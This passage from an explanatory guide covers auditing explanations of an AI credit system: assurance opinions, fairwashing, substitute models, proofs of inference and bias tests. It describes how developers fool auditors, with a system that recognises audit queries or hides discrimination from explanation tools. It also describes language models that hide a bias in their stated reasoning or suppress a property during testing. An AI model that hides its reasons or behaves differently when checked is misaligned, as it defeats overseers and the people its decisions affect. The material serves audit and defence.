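> We give limited assurance on the developer's explanation of its credit system for January to June, which we examined against the criteria published with it. Based on the work described here, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the explanation fails to meet those criteria in any material respect. This is substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance opinion would give. We recounted the approvals and the rule list's matches for all 1,000 applicants, and the totals matched the lender's records. We reran 161 randomly chosen applications with a different postcode, and no decision changed. We asked the developer's staff how they chose the rule list, but did not read the developer's records of other rule lists it may have tried. We did not examine the fraud filter or count the people it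 rejected. We tested only postcode as a possible stand-in for race. We express no view on why the system refused any particular applicant, or on whether the approval gap is lawful.

To give reasonable assurance, the verifier reruns all 1,000 applications with different postcodes and finds that 4 decisions change, which is within the promised limit. The verifier also reads the development records, which show that the developer tried 20 rule lists with similar fidelity and published the one with the smallest gap. The fraud filter's records show 100 rejected applications, and including them would raise the system's gap to 16.2 points. The verifier asks the developer to add these facts to the explanation, and the developer agrees.

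> *Reasonable assurance opinion*
>
> In our opinion, the developer's explanation of its credit system for January to June meets the criteria published with it in all material respects. Readers should notice that the developer, as it discloses, tried 20 rule lists and published the one with the smallest approval gap, so they should not use this list to judge how the system treats the two groups. They should also notice that the system's approval gap of 13 points excludes 100 people whom a fraud filter rejected. With them included, the gap is 16.2 points. We did not test every input, or combination of inputs, that could stand in for race, or examine any version of the system released after 30 June. We express no view on why the system refused any particular applicant, or on whether the approval gap is lawful.

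## Confirming that the system examined is the one in use

The reasonable assurance opinion on the lender's explanation has a weakness because the verifier reran the 1,000 applications on a system that the developer supplied. If the developer had supplied a more lenient copy, the opinion would be wrong about the system that refuses real applicants, even if it described the copy accurately.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a developer could make the system examined differ from the one in use. The developer could use one model to make decisions and another to explain them, swap models for particular people, or change the model after the audit. Keeping the model confidential makes all of this easier. A verifier therefore has to establish which system is in use before testing claims about it.

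### The Volkswagen emissions case

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the standard laboratory test. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and relaxed them on the road. In official tests, laboratories correctly measured emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, as within US limits, but those results did not reflect how the cars ran for their owners.

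The people who exposed this were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, expected diesel cars in the US to be relatively clean because the limits there were stricter. It hoped the results would help improve European cars. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the US limit.

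This showed whether the laboratory results described the cars in use, because ordinary driving did not trigger the cleaner mode, but it did not explain why the results differed. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after US regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. Some other companies' diesel cars also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, without any manipulated software. A difference between two sources is therefore a reason to investigate, but how strong a reason depends on how much an honest company's results would differ.

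### Why a single interface cannot reveal a substitute

Auditors often examine an AI system by submitting cases through an interface that the developer sets up for them and reading the decisions it returns. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) proves that an auditor who relies on the interface alone cannot detect a substitute system that passes the fairness test.

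The developer sees the auditor's questions and knows the test, so if its real system would fail, it can look for other answers that would pass and return those. A fair system could have given the same answers, so the auditor cannot tell from them that the public gets different ones. Asking more questions does not help, because the developer can substitute those answers too. Substitution is impossible only when no answers could pass, and in that case an honest developer would also fail.

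Looking for contradictions does not help either, since the substitute can be a complete and consistent system. The developer could even publish a faithful explanation of the substitute, and it would pass every test the verifier ran through the interface.

### Comparing the interface with real decisions

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a two-source audit. The auditor collects decisions from a source that the developer cannot tailor to the audit, such as the website that ordinary users see, and checks whether the interface provided to auditors gives the same answers. Researchers have found discrepancies at TikTok during the 2024 European elections and in Meta's advertising system, although a discrepancy can come from a fault rather than deliberate tailoring.

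The two sources seldom match exactly. A hiring system's interface might have a field for gender, for example, while real applicants send only a CV. The auditor can guess gender from first names, and in the paper's experiment a rule based on the last letters of French names was right 94.2% of the time. The wrong guesses produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons even if the developer is honest.

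Now suppose the developer alters 5% of the answers. A mismatch occurs when the auditor matches a case correctly and the developer has altered the answer, or when the auditor matches it wrongly and the answer is honest:

*mismatch rate = 0.05 × 0.942 + 0.95 × 0.058 = 10.2%*

That is about 13 mismatches in 127 comparisons. The alarm threshold is also 13, which the auditor chose because an honest developer would reach it less than 5% of the time.

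| Share of answers altered | Expected mismatches in 127 | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3% |
| 1.5% | 9.1 | 12% |
| 5% | 13.0 | 54% |
| 10% | 18.6 | 94% |

A developer who altered 5% of the answers would therefore go undetected almost half the time. With 400 comparisons, the chance of detection would rise to about 94%.

The researchers had no access to a real audit interface, so they simulated one with census data. Their system gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the rate for men. To reach the 80% that the test required, the simulated developer had to turn 32% of women's refusals into approvals. The audit used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons and detected the manipulation 70% of the time. About 340 comparisons made detection almost certain but left fewer queries for measuring fairness. For other methods of manipulation, detection ranged from 37% to 80%.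 Manipulation was hardest to detect when the developer changed the refusals of the women who had come closest to approval.

The 70% cannot be compared with the table, because the table counts alterations as a share of all answers, not of women's refusals. The 70% also seems lower than the formula predicts for so much manipulation. A verifier should simulate their own case before relying on either figure.

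The method works best against severe bias, because the developer has to alter many answers to hide it. The lender's bias is milder. The lender could reach the four-fifths ratio by showing the verifier 15 extra approvals in the second group, or 1.5% of all answers. With 127 comparisons of this quality, the verifier would detect the changes about one time in eight.

Matching records more reliably would help the verifier more than making extra comparisons. The lender's refusal letters carry application numbers, so the verifier can match each letter to its record without guessing, and one unexplained discrepancy between the two justifies questions. If the verifier could check 127 of the 1,000 decisions at random, the chance of including at least one of the 15 altered ones would be about 87%. Applicants who volunteer their letters are not a random sample, but this matters less here than it would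 for measuring the approval gap, because each letter only has to agree with its own record.

### Who may calibrate the check

The developer must not supply the data that the auditor uses to estimate how often honest answers mismatch. If the developer alters 5% of the answers and persuades the auditor that the matching method is only 89.8% accurate, the auditor will expect 13 mismatches, find about 13 and suspect nothing. Making more comparisons would not help, because the number of mismatches the auditor expects would rise proportionally. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore want auditors to calibrate the method with outside sources such as censuses and surveys, and they compare this rule to the independence of financial auditors.

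The developer must also be unable to manipulate the second source. A developer who can recognise the verifier's visits to its public website can return the substitute's answers there too, just as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests. Verifiers can make their visits harder to recognise by changing their IP addresses and behaving like ordinary users.

### What each kind of access allows

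A verifier with more access does not have to infer so much from mismatches.

| Access | What the verifier can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Measure approval rates and see how altered applications change the result | The developer may have connected a substitute |
| Internal records as well | See which version ran on which date, what filters came before it and what the system decided | The records may be incomplete or edited |
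| Full access to the model | Rerun any case, examine the model's workings and search for code that recognises an audit | The copy may not be the version in use |

Even with full access to a model, the verifier therefore still has to confirm that it made the real decisions. This is fairly easy in the lender's case. The verifier takes the 1,000 applications and decisions from the lender's own database, reruns the applications on the developer's model and checks that every decision matches. The verifier then checks the database against a sample of letters from applicants. To deceive the verifier, the developer would need the lender's help, and the letters could still expose the deception.

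Language models are harder to rerun with the same result, because rounding in their calculations varies with the hardware and with how many requests the computer handles together. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that one changed word can then change everything after it. Two outputs may therefore differ even when they come from the same system.

*TOPLOC* avoids this problem by comparing compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which tolerate small rounding differences. In its tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. But the verifier needs a copy of the model. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that such methods also require the full prompt and the random seed used to generate the answer, which customers of a company with a secret model never have.

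### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting full access. A model can cost a great deal to train, and a copy on the verifier's computers is one more that could be stolen. The lender's records also contain applicants' personal data.

Brundage and colleagues propose that some members of the audit team examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If this is too risky, an AI system could summarise or analyse the material for the auditors. The public would get a shortened or redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full one. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their systems, so developers can hardly argue that confidentiality rules out an audit.

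These arrangements are easier to accept for reading than for testing, because a verifier who works on the developer's premises and computers again relies on an environment the developer controls. At a minimum, the verifier should choose the test cases, bring the real decisions from elsewhere and keep a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the model. This is a short code calculated from the model file that changes if anything in the file does. It reveals nothing useful about the model, so the developer loses little by letting the verifier take it away.

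### Proofs that an explanation came from a particular model

Cryptography may eventually let outsiders check a secret model without seeing it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to one model without revealing it. For each decision, the developer then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the decision and reveals nothing more about the model.

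Yadav and colleagues extended this to explanations. In their system, a bank commits to a model and to the settings of LIME. LIME works from a set of similar cases, and a bank that chose them itself could steer the explanation. The bank and the applicant therefore each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine the cases. The applicant receives the decision, the explanation and a proof that the bank calculated both using the model and settings it committed to.

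A proof took up to 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes long. At that speed, proofs for the lender's 1,000 applicants would take at most 25 hours on one server, which is acceptable for loan decisions. But the experiment used tiny models (neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and groups of five or six decision trees), and a commercial credit system could be much larger.

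Proofs for large language models have improved quickly but are still slow. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider prove that a response came from the model it committed to. Song puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times what a provider normally needs to process the prompt. According to *Maverick* (2026), FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on one high-end chip to prove one token (roughly a word or part of one) after a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

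Solberg's own system, Sable, can prove that 4,096 tokens came from a given model with 32 billion parameters. The proof takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the model, so Solberg recommends Sable for models that are already public.

Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because exact proofs don't work when rounding varies. On one set of texts, Sable's whole-number version of its main test model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Song objects that such proofs cover a substitute, not the model customers use. Solberg answers that the provider should serve customers the whole-number version. The proof would then apply to the model in use, but that model would be somewhat less accurate.

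Methods that need less computation check only a random part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and mentions detecting fairwashing by substitution as a possible use. The method is good at detecting a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, but it gives weaker guarantees than a full proof and reveals parts of the model. Song's method hides the model and works with its normal version, but at the default settings a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong every time and still pass. That tolerance is far too wide for a lender, whose fairness result can depend on 15 decisions in 1,000.

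### What the proofs cannot show

A valid proof shows that the developer followed the stated procedure with the committed model, but not that the procedure gives a faithful explanation. LIME can omit the input that mattered most even when the developer runs it correctly, and the proof would still be valid. It would also be valid if the developer had tried several settings and committed to the most flattering. Similarly, proving that a language model wrote its stated reasons does not show that the reasons are true.

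Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could also train a model to make biased decisions and give innocent explanations for them. They suggest proofs of training as a defence. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The proof shows that a model was trained on a particular dataset by the stated procedure, without disclosing the data. A verifier must still examine the data and the procedure to judge whether they are acceptable.

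Each proof also covers only the decision it is attached to. The lender could attach proofs to most decisions and send the rest through another system, or reject people with a fraud filter that has no commitment. A verifier would still have to compare the number of valid proofs with the number of people who applied.

Today, a verifier who has a lender's model, its database and a sample of its letters can establish more than these proofs can, at lower cost. The proofs are more promising for people no verifier represents, such as a refused applicant who wants to check one explanation at home.

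### Changes after the audit

The developer can release a new version the day after the verifier signs. The lender might also have honest reasons to change other parts of the system, such as raising the score needed for approval, buying credit data from a new supplier or adjusting the fraud filter. A fingerprint of the model file would stay the same after any of these changes, so the verifier should also take fingerprints of the settings and the surrounding software. Even if nothing in the system changes, the approval gap can change because different people apply.

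Brundage and colleagues recommend combining three kinds of review. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, at regular intervals. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would watch for changes in the system's behaviour and settings. For the lender, a new fingerprint could trigger a rerun of recent applications. The applications should be fresh cases, because a developer who knows the test cases can make sure a new version handles them well.

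A regulator could also repeat the two-source comparison at low intensity and collect more decisions when something looks wrong, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest. But repetition produces false alarms. With 127 comparisons and an alarm at 13 mismatches, an honest developer has about a 3% chance of setting off the alarm each time. With monthly checks, about one in three honest developers would set it off at least once a year. The regulator should therefore respond to a first alarm with a larger comparison and a request for records, rather than accuse the developer of cheating.

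## Testing whether the explanation is true and complete

Once the verifier knows which system makes the lender's decisions, six tests can help show whether the developer's explanation of it is true and leaves out nothing important. No single test is enough. For example, the lender's rule list would easily pass the first test and do well on the second, even though it hides more than half of the approval gap. All the lender's figures are invented.

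### Recomputing the explanation

The verifier reruns the stated method with the stated settings on the same cases and compares the result with what the developer published. If the method involves chance, the verifier also needs the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. A mismatch may mean the developer misdescribed the settings, edited the output or used another system. For instance, the developer might claim to have compared each applicant with all applicants, but the SHAP values match only when the verifier compares each applicant with approved applicants.

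A published explanation can match an auditor's recomputation even when the company cherry-picked it. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied explanations that tell people what change would have reversed a decision. One decision usually has many such explanations. In an experiment with census data, an imaginary company generated ten for each person and avoided publishing any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the company claimed to publish the explanation with the smallest overall change, an auditor exposed it by recomputing the explanations for ten people. When it claimed to publish the one that changed the fewest inputs, all ten matched, because explanations often tied on that measure. The auditor had to check 100 people to find 8 mismatches.

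A company can also choose its criterion for selecting an explanation after seeing the results. In one of the paper's examples, a lender refuses a woman of 30 who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. She would have succeeded as a man earning €28,000, or as a woman of 31 earning €26,000 in a permanent job. The first explanation changes two inputs and the second changes three, so a lender that had to minimise the number of changes would give the first, which reveals the role of gender. If it had to minimise a standard measure of distance, it would give the second, which scores 1.025 against 1.044 for the first. A lender that gives the second explanation and announces the distance measure afterwards will pass the test.

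Scores for explanation quality do not help much because they vary widely by chance. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the explanations that avoided sensitive inputs changed fewer inputs on average than the unrestricted ones. Hinns and colleagues conclude that rules should fix the criterion and the random seeds in advance. In an assurance engagement, the verifier could ask for both before the developer generates any explanations.

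A developer can also build a system that fools the explanation method. SHAP and LIME work partly by feeding the system artificial cases, and Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a system can discriminate against real people but not in the artificial cases. A verifier who reran the method would get the same explanation, which would show no discrimination. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated this attack and found that a quality measure called AXE always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. A verifier could use such a measure as a second check.

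Some explanations take too much computation to recompute in full. To trace a decision to particular training data, a developer may have to retrain the model many times. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) offers a protocol in which the number of times the verifier must retrain the model does not grow with the size of the dataset. Its guarantee holds even if the developer has unlimited computing power.

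### Measuring fidelity on fresh cases

A developer may have tuned the rule list to the 1,000 applicants it used to calculate the published fidelity. The verifier therefore runs new applicants, such as 500 from each group who applied in July, through the same version of the system and checks how often the list matches its decisions. Suppose the list matches 904 of the 1,000 decisions, with rates of 94.4% in the first group and 86.4% in the second. The published figures were 94.8% and 87.2%, so the list matches the system almost as well on new applicants, though it still fits the second group worse.

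A sharp drop would be a clear failure, but the lack of one is weak evidence of honesty. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) built surrogates that showed less than half of a system's unfairness, then tested them on people whose data they had not used to build the surrogates. Fidelity and unfairness stayed about the same. Fidelity often stayed high even when the researchers replaced the system. One surrogate matched 95% of a neural network's decisions on census data and between 93% and 95% of the decisions of three other kinds of model. High fidelity therefore does not even show that the developer made the explanation for the system in use.

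The verifier can learn more from the direction of the errors by separating the original 1,000 applicants into those the system approved and those it refused.

| What the rule list does | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Approves people whom the system approved | 229 of 250 (91.6%) | 163 of 185 (88.1%) |
| Approves people whom the system refused | 5 of 250 (2.0%) | 42 of 315 (13.3%) |

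The list turns refusals into approvals more than six times as often in the second group. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues based a detector called FRAUD-Detect on this kind of comparison. It measures the difference between the two columns using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. The auditor flags the explanation if the divergence exceeds a chosen limit.

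The choice of limit matters a great deal. In a test on records of Florida offenders, one system had a gap of 21.4 points. With a limit of 0.2, a developer who knew about the detector could still produce a surrogate with no gap, but with a limit of 0.1, the smallest achievable gap was 10.7 points. The lender's rule list scores 0.089 or 0.154, depending on which group comes first in the formula, so at a limit of 0.1 the order determines whether it passes. The verifier needs to set both the limit and the order before calculating anything.

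Even a high score is not proof of manipulation, because honest explanations can also fit a minority worse.

### Comparing the approval gaps

The verifier calculates the gap between the two groups twice, once from the system's decisions and once from the rule list's. The lender's list clearly fails, because its decisions produce a gap of 5.8 points and the system's produce a gap of 13.

The cause is harder to establish. Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that an imperfect surrogate understates the gap even if it makes errors at the same rates in both groups. In that case:

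*surrogate's gap = real gap × (share of approvals it reproduces − share of refusals it turns into approvals)*

The lender's list reproduces 392 of the system's 435 approvals (90.1%) and approves 47 of the 565 people whom the system refused (8.3%). If those rates were the same in both groups, the list's gap between them would be 13 × 0.818, or 10.6 points. Ordinary simplification therefore explains about 2.4 of the missing 7.2 points. The other 4.8 come from differences in the list's error rates between the two groups, and the verifier should ask the developer about those differences.

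A list could show the same approval gap as the system and still be wrong, because it could approve the correct number of people in each group but choose the wrong people. It could also match the system's approval rates but treat applicants who would have repaid differently, and some definitions of fairness compare that treatment instead. A lender seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the verifier may have to rely on approval rates. The verifier cannot calculate an approval gap from a SHAP chart or a refusal letter, and can at most ask for the system's gap to appear beside it.

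### Changing an input

If a developer claims that an input does not matter, the verifier can test this by changing only that input and rerunning the application. In the lender's case, changing only the postcode reversed 4 decisions in 1,000, below the promised limit of 1 in 100.

Suppose the verifier then gives every applicant a postcode and a length of residence typical of the first group. Changing the length of residence alone reverses 9 decisions, but changing both inputs together reverses 31, all from refusal to approval and 27 of them in the second group. The gap falls from 13 points to 8.4. The developer's statement about postcodes is still true, but it omits the combined effect of postcode and length of residence, which accounts for about a third of the gap.

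This is the most direct of the six tests, and one reversal is enough to refute a claim that an input never matters. Finding no reversals proves much less, because the verifier can try only some of the possible combinations. A system may also behave oddly when an altered application describes someone who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years at one address. Taking the new values from real applicants with similar records reduces this problem and makes the altered cases harder to detect for a system designed to deceive the verifier.

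Changing only the field for race or sex may not show its full effect on a system's output. If discrimination has lowered someone's income, changing their recorded race but not their income removes only part of the effect of race. Popoola and Sheppard argue that using observed data to determine whether a system's explanations are fair requires assumptions about what causes what. The verifier can report what happened when the field changed, but should not present that as the whole effect of race.

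### Searching for other explanations

Many rule lists fit the lender's system about as well as the published one, so the verifier can measure how much the gap varies among them. Aïvodji and colleagues proposed this in 2021, after finding that fidelity alone was a poor guide. They fix a type of explanation and a minimum fidelity, then search for the explanations with the smallest and largest gaps. They adapted this search from a method that Coston and colleagues developed for predictive models.

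A dishonest developer can use a similar search. In the 2019 fairwashing experiments, Aïvodji and colleagues gave each rule list a score and looked for the lowest:

*score = (1 − β) × share of decisions it gets wrong + β × its approval gap + λ × number of rules*

The developer chooses β, the weight on looking fair, and λ, the penalty for length. Suppose two lists are equally long. The first has a fidelity of 92% and a gap of 10.9 points. The second, which the lender published, has a fidelity of 91% and a gap of 5.8 points. If β is 0, only fidelity counts, and the first list wins with an error of 0.08 against 0.09. If β is 0.5, the published list wins with the lower score before the length penalty, 0.074 against 0.0945. The developer has then given up one point of fidelity to hide about five more points of the gap.

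For this test, the verifier needs only the applicants' data, their groups and the system's decisions. Suppose the search covers rule lists of up to six rules with a fidelity of at least 90%, and finds gaps from 4.9 to 15.2 points. The published figure of 5.8 points is close to the bottom of that range. The verifier should report the whole range so that readers can see that no rule list of this kind can be trusted to show the gap, even one a scrupulous developer might have published.

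The width of the range depends on the system, the minimum fidelity and the type of explanation. In the 2021 experiments, the range was wider for the census data than for the Florida records, so misleading explanations were easier to produce for the census model. Raising the minimum fidelity to 95% would probably narrow the range, and searching decision trees instead of rule lists might change it. A published gap near the bottom of the range is a good reason to read the developer's working records, but the search cannot show that the developer chose the list because of its gap.

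### Checking similar cases

If two applicants receive the same explanation, they should receive the same decision. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, call this consistency. Their stricter requirement, sufficiency, is that if one applicant's explanation is also true of a second applicant, both should get the same decision, even if the lender gave the second a different explanation.

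Everyone who receives a refusal letter has been refused, so consistency is trivial here and sufficiency is more revealing. Suppose the lender tells an applicant that it refused her because her debts exceeded 40% of her income. Of the 160 applicants with debts above that level, the system refused 120 and approved 40, so the sufficiency of her explanation is 75%. Some other factor, which the letter leaves out, must have separated her from the 40 who got loans.

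The test works only if explanations recur. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no finite sample can verify an explanation method that gives everyone a different explanation. SHAP, for example, is perfectly consistent by construction, because two people with identical SHAP values must have identical scores. But hardly any two people have identical SHAP values, and the measured consistency on census data was 0.02.

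Rounding the values can fix this, but the score then depends on how they are rounded. Coarse rounding raised the score on the same data to 0.95, while counting explanations as the same if they ranked the inputs in the same order raised it only to 0.15. A developer could report almost any score by choosing what counts as the same explanation. Estimating the score also requires a large sample when there are many possible explanations. For a decision tree with 2,048 endings, each a possible explanation, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 cases, although the true value was 1.

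### Explanations of single decisions

Refused applicants who pool their letters and decisions to check their explanations without the lender's help may need an enormous number of people, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*.

An explanation of a decision can be treated as a simple rule that covers the person who received it and others like them. For example, "People with an income like yours and debts above 40% are refused" covers everyone who fits that description. The explanation is accurate if the rule matches the system's decisions for most of these people. To check this, the auditor has to see the system's decisions about several of them.

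The number of people the auditor needs is therefore roughly proportional to:

*1 ÷ share of the population covered by the narrowest explanation*

If every explanation covers at least 2% of applicants, the lender's 1,000 cases will include about 20 or more people covered by each one, which may be enough for a rough check. If some explanations cover only one applicant in 5,000, the auditor will usually find nobody to compare with the person who received the explanation. The proof applies to every method of auditing from such data, so better statistical methods will not solve the problem.

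Explanations tend to become narrower as a system uses more inputs. In an example the researchers constructed, a simple linear explanation must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the people it covers or cover a very small share of the population. That share is at most 1 in 81 with 5 inputs, 1 in 19,683 with 10, and about 1 in 1.2 billion with 20. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) further supports the negative result for explanations that predict the same decision for everyone they cover.

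Lenders still have some reason for optimism despite this result, because real loan data may not resemble the constructed example and some methods look for explanations that cover as many people as possible. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that one of these methods, Anchors, can give auditable explanations for data with few inputs. In Dasgupta and colleagues' census experiment, one such explanation applied to 1,690 people, and the system had made the same prediction for 1,655 of them. The result does not cover SHAP, which specifies no region, but a SHAP value is no easier to check because it does not indicate which other people it applies to.

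### What greater access changes

An auditor who can run the system can test an explanation without waiting for similar people to apply. The auditor takes one refused applicant's file, generates variants within the region that the explanation covers, and checks whether the system refuses them too. As with the refusal letters, 59 variants without a mismatch rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Doing this for all 565 refused applicants takes 33,335 runs, a modest amount of computation for a typical credit model. However, the variants must resemble real applicants, or the results may not reflect how the system treats real people.

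Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg similarly conclude that collectives of users can never guarantee that such explanations are accurate, and that the only option is an auditor with more access to the model. They don't specify exactly what access the auditor needs. In the lender's case, that access would include the model, the applicants' data and the code that produced the explanations.

Access also reduces the cost of checking expensive claims. When a person has to judge each output, a developer may be able to pay for thousands of judgments and an auditor for only a few hundred. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developer runs many evaluations and an auditor with partial access repeats far fewer of them. This could help with a claim such as "95% of our refusal letters are understandable", although both sides would first have to agree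 on what "understandable" means.

Even with full access, a verifier cannot see which explanations the developer discarded. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance". The verifier can confirm that the published explanation follows the stated procedure, but the developer may have run other procedures and deleted the results.

### Testing a language model's stated reasons

When a language model makes the decision and explains it in words, the verifier can introduce a possible influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. The verifier can use pairs of files that differ in one detail, as in the experiment that varied loan applicants' religion. If the decision changes and neither explanation mentions religion, the explanations have left out something that probably mattered.

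Arcuschin and colleagues read the reasons only in pairs where the decision changed. Religion may not have mattered in the other pairs, so they are of little use for judging whether the reasons are complete. The researchers also checked whether the changes were mainly in one direction, since a model may give different answers to the same question by chance.

Suppose 25 decisions change, 20 in favour of one religion and 5 against. If religion made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time, so the result is convincing if religion was the only factor tested. But a verifier who tests 20 factors has 20 chances of a false alarm. The usual correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 20, which gives 0.25%. A 20-to-5 split doesn't meet that threshold, though a 21-to-4 split would.

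The verifier also has to decide how often a model may leave a factor out of its explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues called a bias hidden if the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision had changed. That threshold is reasonable for a study of whether hidden biases exist, but too lenient for assurance. If a model cited religion in 31% of those responses, its bias would not count as hidden, even though most of the affected applicants would receive an explanation that omitted it.

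A mention does not prove honesty either, because the model may cite a factor that had no effect on that decision. The model may also cite something associated with religion without naming religion, and the researchers' method does not recognise such indirect references. The method can show that a model leaves out a particular influence, but a clean result covers only the influences the verifier thought to plant.

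### Looking inside the model

*Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify that a model lacks a hidden property, because the model may suppress it during testing. The paper proposes adding evidence from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model through its internal calculations. It supports a pilot but warns that such evidence has clear limits at the current scale of models.

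*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion from this kind of evidence. The study used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the simple task of completing a sentence such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Analysts explain such behaviour by finding a circuit, a small set of connections inside the model that seems to produce it. To find one, they have to choose a search method, a way of switching off connections, a measure of success and several other settings.

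Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. More than half found no circuit that met the required standard. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and half of all pairs of these circuits shared no more than about 4% of their connections. The study converted each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers and the second most common placed it in the late layers, so two careful analysts could give a regulator contradictory accounts of the same system.

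Requiring everyone to use the same measure of success reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. If a standards body specified every setting, analysts would agree much more often. But their agreement would show that they had followed the same procedure, as in the first of the six tests, not that they had found the real mechanism.

The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, so they were not meaningless. The study covered only one small model and one task, and Mahale does not claim that the result holds for larger models. For now, a verifier could use a circuit as a lead, for example to decide which inputs to change, but should not give assurance on a statement based only on a circuit.

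### AI agents as auditors

AI already performs many of the steps in some of these tests. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, a language model read 30 sample files for each task and suggested factors that might influence decisions. Language models then rewrote the files to add or remove each factor and judged whether the tested model had cited it in its reasons. The program dropped unpromising factors early, which cut the number of queries by about a third. It found biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and others they had not looked for, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications.

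The researchers checked the program by instructing a model to favour or penalise certain applicants, and either to hide this bias in its reasoning or to state it openly. The program detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly dismissed all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the model's ordinary financial reasoning contained related words, which the program counted as disclosure.

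The AI judge's mistakes matter more in assurance than in research. The judge agreed with human readers on 84% of a sample of 100 responses, and when it erred, it tended to say the model had disclosed a factor when people thought it had not. The researchers accepted this because they cared more about avoiding false accusations than about finding every bias. A verifier who reports that nothing came to their attention should worry more about missed biases, because each one makes a clean report more likely. The verifier should at least have people read the responses in which the judge found a disclosure.

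Rewriting a file to change only one factor is also hard. A quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors because the altered files changed something else as well. The program can test only the factors that a language model suggests or that people add. A credit specialist might suspect that length of residence matters long before a general-purpose model suggests it.

Other tools check documents instead of systems. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes one that uses a language model to compare a written account of a circuit with a checklist of the evidence the account should contain. The tool could save a verifier time and expose an account that skips an important check. But it looks for evidence in the text, so an account that describes an experiment nobody performed might pass.

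### Which claims a verifier can check

The table assumes that the verifier has the system, its records and the code that produced the explanation.

| Claim | Can a verifier check it? | How, or what stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| "We produced this explanation with the stated method" | Yes | Recompute it with the same data, settings and seed |
| "The rule list matches 91% of decisions" | Yes | Count the matches, for each group and on fresh cases |
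| "The system's approval gap is 13 points" | Yes, if the applicants' groups are known | Count the decisions |
| "Changing only the postcode reverses fewer than 1 decision in 100" | Yes | Rerun the applications |
| "You would have been approved with £2,000 less debt" | Yes | Rerun that application |
| "The rule list gives a fair picture of the system" | In part | The range of gaps covers one type of explanation at a time |
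| "This reason applies to everyone in your position" | In part | The result depends on who counts as being in the same position |
| "Nothing in the system stands in for race" | In part | The verifier can test only some inputs and combinations |
| "The model's stated reasons include whatever swayed it" | In part | The verifier can test only the influences they think to plant |
| "Income was the main reason", as a fact about the system | No | Different methods give different answers, and none is uniquely right |
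| "The system reasons in the same way about both groups" | No | The answer depends on assumptions about cause and effect |
| "We did not discard a less flattering explanation" | No | Records can disprove this, but complete records are impossible to guarantee |

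## Choosing, paying and checking the verifier

A verifier who can run all these tests may still skip those that could embarrass the developer if the developer pays the fee and decides whom to hire next year. Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, in both finance and sustainability. Some of the best evidence on how this affects auditors' honesty, and how to improve it, comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

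### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the state regulator. Under the original rules, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

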